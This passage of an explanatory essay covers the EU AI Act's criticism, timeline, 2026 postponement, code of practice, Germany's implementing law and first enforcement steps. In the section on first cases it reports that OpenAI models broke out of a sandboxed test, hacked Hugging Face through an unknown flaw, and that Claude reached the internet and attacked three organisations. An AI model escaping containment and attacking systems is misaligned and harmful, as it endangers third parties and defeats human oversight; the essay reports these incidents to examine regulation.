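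More basically, Hacker also doubted that the law should prescribe how developers choose their training data. German law already forbids employers to discriminate, with or without AI, and an employer whose software discriminates is liable even if nobody intended it. The usual answer is that AI is so complex that people may not understand how a decision came about. A rejected applicant who doesn't know that a program ranked her low because of her age will never sue, so a rule that applies only after the harm does little for her. Hacker knew this argument and still wanted the law to rely more on rules about results.

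Hacker thought the police rules, by contrast, were too lax. He doubted that the administrative authorities with the power to approve live facial recognition are as independent as courts. Supervision is also national, so in Hungary, he warned, a Hungarian authority would have to stop the Hungarian police from identifying opposition supporters at demonstrations. This worry gained support in March 2025, when Hungary's parliament allowed the police to use facial recognition against people attending banned Pride marches. Hacker also thought the rules for searching recorded footage were much too weak, because the police could avoid the stricter rules for live surveillance by waiting a few days.

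The Act does not itself authorise any police force to use facial recognition. Each country must first pass its own law, which may be stricter than the Act or forbid the practice entirely. The police generally need authorisation and a link to a criminal offence to search recorded footage this way, except when they are first trying to identify a suspect. Hacker accepted that these minimum rules were better than none. Although they protect people well where the government already respects their rights, they do so rather badly in the kind of country he was worried about.

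The other main criticism of the Act as too weak was that companies largely check themselves. Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, argue that it leaves critical tasks to AI providers "without adequate oversight or effective mechanisms for redress". Yeung was a member of the expert group that advised the Commission on AI from 2018, and Smuha was the group's first coordinator. They trace the problem to the decision to regulate AI like toys or measuring instruments. Unlike a parent buying a toy, someone whose benefits application goes through a faulty program did not choose it and may not know it exists. Smuha and Yeung also criticise the high-risk filter, which Wachter had opposed in December.

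Providers can't use the filter for a listed system that profiles individuals, such as a program that ranks job applicants, because such a system always counts as high-risk. Authorities can also audit providers, fine them and exclude their products from the EU market. Requiring an outside inspector for every high-risk system would be safer, but the cost would fall hardest on the small firms that Ommer was worried about.

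Smuha and Yeung's criticism on redress is harder to answer. The final law gives people a right to complain to an authority and a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. Hacker called the right to an explanation a completely toothless tiger and said the courts already interpret the EU's data protection law as granting more.

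## The rules take effect, 2025 to 2026

When the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, no company had to change anything yet. The duties were to start on four dates over the next three years.

The bans took effect first, on 2 February 2025, along with a duty of "AI literacy". Organisations that provide AI or use it professionally had to make sure their staff knew enough about it, whatever the risk category. An accountancy firm with ten employees had this duty even if it only used a chatbot to draft letters. The Act sets no specific fine for breaching this duty. Nobody could fine a company for breaking the bans until August, when the rules on penalties began to apply.

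The duties for companies such as OpenAI, Google and Mistral that make general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. They applied to new models from that date, while providers of models already on the market had two more years to comply. The duties were binding, but nobody could enforce them for the first year because the Commission could not fine model providers until August 2026.

Most of the other rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 (Taylor Wessing, 2025). They included the high-risk requirements for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and the transparency duties for chatbots and generated content. The requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, were due to apply from 2 August 2027.

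The high-risk rules did not start on time. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act. Parliament and the Council adopted it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and the EU published it on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied. The Slovenian regulator AKOS and the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) list the new dates.

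| Duty | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans, AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking, for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |
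| High-risk systems in listed areas | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for the listed uses and by 12 for products. It did not change the dates for general-purpose models, and its two new bans made the Act stricter in one respect.

### The code of practice

The Act's duties for general-purpose models are short and rather abstract. The provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks, but the Act doesn't specify which tests this requires. Independent experts wrote a code of practice to fill in the details, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025.

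The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the longest chapter, on safety and security, applies only to those whose models pose systemic risk. Under that chapter, a company decides in advance how much risk it would accept and what it will do if a model gets close to that level. It has to examine four dangers in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; attacks on computer systems; large-scale manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. If a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, the company has five days to send the AI Office a first report.

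Signing the code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show that they meet their legal duties, while others must show this another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. It still has the same legal duties as the other companies.

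Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed too. In 2023 Germany, France and Italy had asked for a mandatory code with no penalties at first. The resulting code is instead voluntary, but it is backed by a binding law with fines.

### Germany's late law

An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, but each country has to decide which of its authorities will enforce it. Germany missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for doing so. Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act* attributes the delay to the early end of the coalition government in late 2024. The next government was also slow. Science Media Center arranged a press briefing on the German bill, but the government did not publish the bill the day before as expected, so the experts had to discuss the AI Act more generally.

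The Bundestag voted on the bill on 11 June 2026. The law, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), is dated 22 July and appeared in the official gazette on 28 July. It entered into force the next day, four days short of a year late. Until then, no German authority had the power to fine a German company under the Act for breaking one of its bans.

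That power now lies mainly with the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that regulates electricity, gas, telecommunications, post and railways. According to Bundesnetzagentur (2026), it monitors AI in areas such as education, critical infrastructure and worker management. It also takes complaints from the public and forwards them when another authority is responsible. For example, a job applicant in Munich might suspect that the software in a video interview was reading her emotions, which the Act forbids in the workplace. She can complain to the Bundesnetzagentur without first working out who supervises the employer.

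Other authorities supervise AI in the sectors they already oversee. BaFin, the financial regulator, covers finance, and the states' media authorities cover the media. This saves banks from dealing with a second regulator, but the authorities could interpret the same law differently. Alongside the law, the Bundestag passed a resolution calling for efficient and uniform supervision, and the Bundesnetzagentur has a coordination centre for that purpose. The industry association Bitkom was mostly pleased. In its *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), Susanne Dehmel of its management called the law good news because companies would finally know who was responsible for what.

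The agency also runs a help desk with an online tool for estimating a system's risk level, and it is setting up a regulatory sandbox, mainly for small and medium-sized firms. This at least partly answers Björn Ommer's question of how the special treatment for small firms would work.

In December 2026 the law is in force, but the Bundesnetzagentur can enforce only part of the AI Act. It can act on the bans and the transparency duties, while the high-risk requirements are still a year away. The Deutscher Bundestag added a clause in committee requiring the government to evaluate the new structure within 18 months, by the end of January 2028. The high-risk rules will have applied for about eight weeks by then, too short a time to learn much about how well the authorities handle them. A second evaluation, of how effective the supervision is, must follow within three years of the law taking effect.

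### Was the delay justified?

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman said there would be none. Four and a half months later the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. The proposal was part of a wider programme, which *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (European Commission, 2025) traces to the Commission's plan for "a simpler and faster Europe".

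The best reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. For example, the Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A standard would tell the maker of a program that ranks job applicants how to measure accuracy and what to document. A maker that follows an officially recognised standard can also presume that it complies with the law. Without a standard, the company has to guess, and may have to redo the work when one comes out. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives this as a main reason for the postponement. Danish Standards writes standards itself, so it has an interest in their importance, but the problem was real. Without the delay, German companies would also have had a supervisory authority for only four days before the rules started.

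More time won't necessarily produce usable standards. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* treats the timeline as one of several problems, along with the standards' complexity, access to them, and who is represented when they are written. The Commission originally wanted the high-risk rules to start once the standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the Council made those dates fixed. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but if the standards are late again, the EU will face the same choice in 2027.

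The delay hurts the people the high-risk rules should protect. A job applicant whom a biased program rejects in spring 2027 won't have the protection legislators promised for August 2026. She can still sue under discrimination law if she finds out about the bias.

The delay also has a permanent effect. The high-risk rules generally don't apply to a system that was already on the market when they start, unless its design changes significantly afterwards or it is meant for public authorities. A hiring program released in November 2027 may therefore never have to meet requirements that would have applied to it under the original timetable. This is a stronger objection to the delay than its length of 16 months. The missing standards may justify giving companies more time, but they don't justify the exemption, because the EU could have required companies to bring those systems into line later.

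The announcement also created uncertainty. From November 2025 until July 2026, a careful company had to prepare for a deadline that would probably move. The Omnibus was supposed to help digital businesses, and BVDW, a German association of such businesses, welcomed it in principle. But BVDW's *Kurzpapier zum Vorschlag der Europäischen Kommission für einen Digital Omnibus* (2025) called the proposal inconsistent on central points and warned of new legal uncertainty.

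Besides delaying rules, the Omnibus simplifies some, and some of the simplifications may protect people better. To find out whether a program disadvantages an ethnic minority, a developer usually needs to know which people in the test data belong to it, but data protection law restricts the use of such information. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Omnibus widens the permission to use it for detecting bias and gives the AI Office a larger role in enforcement. The Omnibus does less for makers of medical software, who face two sets of rules, a burden Philipp Hacker criticised in 2024. It amends the EU's aviation and machinery laws along with the AI Act, but not the medical device regulation, so the main relief for these companies is another year to comply.

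### The first cases

The Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, as planned. The AI Office, which exercises them, can demand documents and test models itself. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million. A provider that gives the Commission incomplete or misleading information also risks a fine.

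By 8 September, the Commission had already used these powers to order leading AI companies to describe their security practices, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter*. The same issue covers ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Sandra Wachter had wanted the AI Act to give independent researchers a right of access. They may now get some data about ChatGPT through the Digital Services Act, though probably not access to the model's internals.

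The first serious cases come from two incidents in the summer. During cybersecurity tests in July, OpenAI's models broke out of an environment that should have kept them off the internet. They then used a previously unknown security flaw to hack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

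In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, announced at a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office had found that the documents the two companies had voluntarily supplied were insufficient. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Virkkunen said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". In Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Luca Bertuzzi, who had leaked the text of the Act in 2024, asked whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test.

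Lawyers disagree with the Commission about this, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts research and development, including testing before a model comes onto the market, so both incidents seem to be exempt if the models were still unreleased. But Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development", not only from its sale or use. That word would be hard to explain if the Act covered nothing before release. The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks into a real company has reached the real world, but it is doubtful that an accidental escape counts as a test there.

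OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code of practice, which lists loss of control among the risks that signatories must examine, so it is awkward for them to argue that an escape is outside the AI Office's remit. But a voluntary code can't extend the law, so the case will probably depend on how the Commission, and perhaps later the EU's courts, read the exemption. If the lawyers who doubt the Commission's powers are right, the Act's safety duties would not apply to a company's most dangerous model while the company kept it in-house for testing.

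On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission was planning formal investigations of both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they could open in December or slip to January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Officially, the Commission has only sent requests for information and is assessing the replies. It has not yet accused either company of breaking the law.

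### The hosts in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 Espenlaub moderated a panel that touched on the politics of AI at the Medientage München, a media conference. His guests were Florian Herrmann, Bavaria's minister for media, Katja Wildermuth, the director general of Bayerischer Rundfunk, and Robin Hermann of the cloud company Stackit. Wildermuth cited a European Broadcasting Union study in which 45% of AI answers contained at least one serious error. She demanded respect for journalists' work, which she said must not simply become fodder for machines.

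Wildermuth made that demand, which relates to the AI Act's copyright duties. Espenlaub asked the questions, and there is no record of him commenting on the Act during the panel.

Kilg gave a keynote at an AI summit while she worked at Deutsche Welle. Medientage München's *AI Summit* announces personal visions of how AI will change newsrooms, trust and responsibility, but does not mention regulation.

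In late summer 2025, in the weeks after the duties for general-purpose models began, an episode of *Der KI-Podcast* covered Anthropic's plan to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle an American lawsuit over pirated books. The episode's published summary does not connect the settlement with the EU's new copyright duty. In another episode from those weeks, Espenlaub and the journalist Ijoma Mangold discussed whether an AI that improves itself would be a fourth "narcissistic wound" to humanity. Freud used the phrase for the injuries he thought Copernicus, Darwin and psychoanalysis had each done to human pride.

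Espenlaub and Schmalzried also discussed a four-year-old who talks to ChatGPT for hours about Thomas the Tank Engine, and how schools should respond when 62% of young people regularly use AI for homework. The Act does little to help teachers with this, since its high-risk rules will not cover a chatbot that writes pupils' homework.

None of the three hosts has a known opinion on the delay, the code of practice or the investigations, so it is impossible to tell whether any of them changed their mind about the Act after it took effect.
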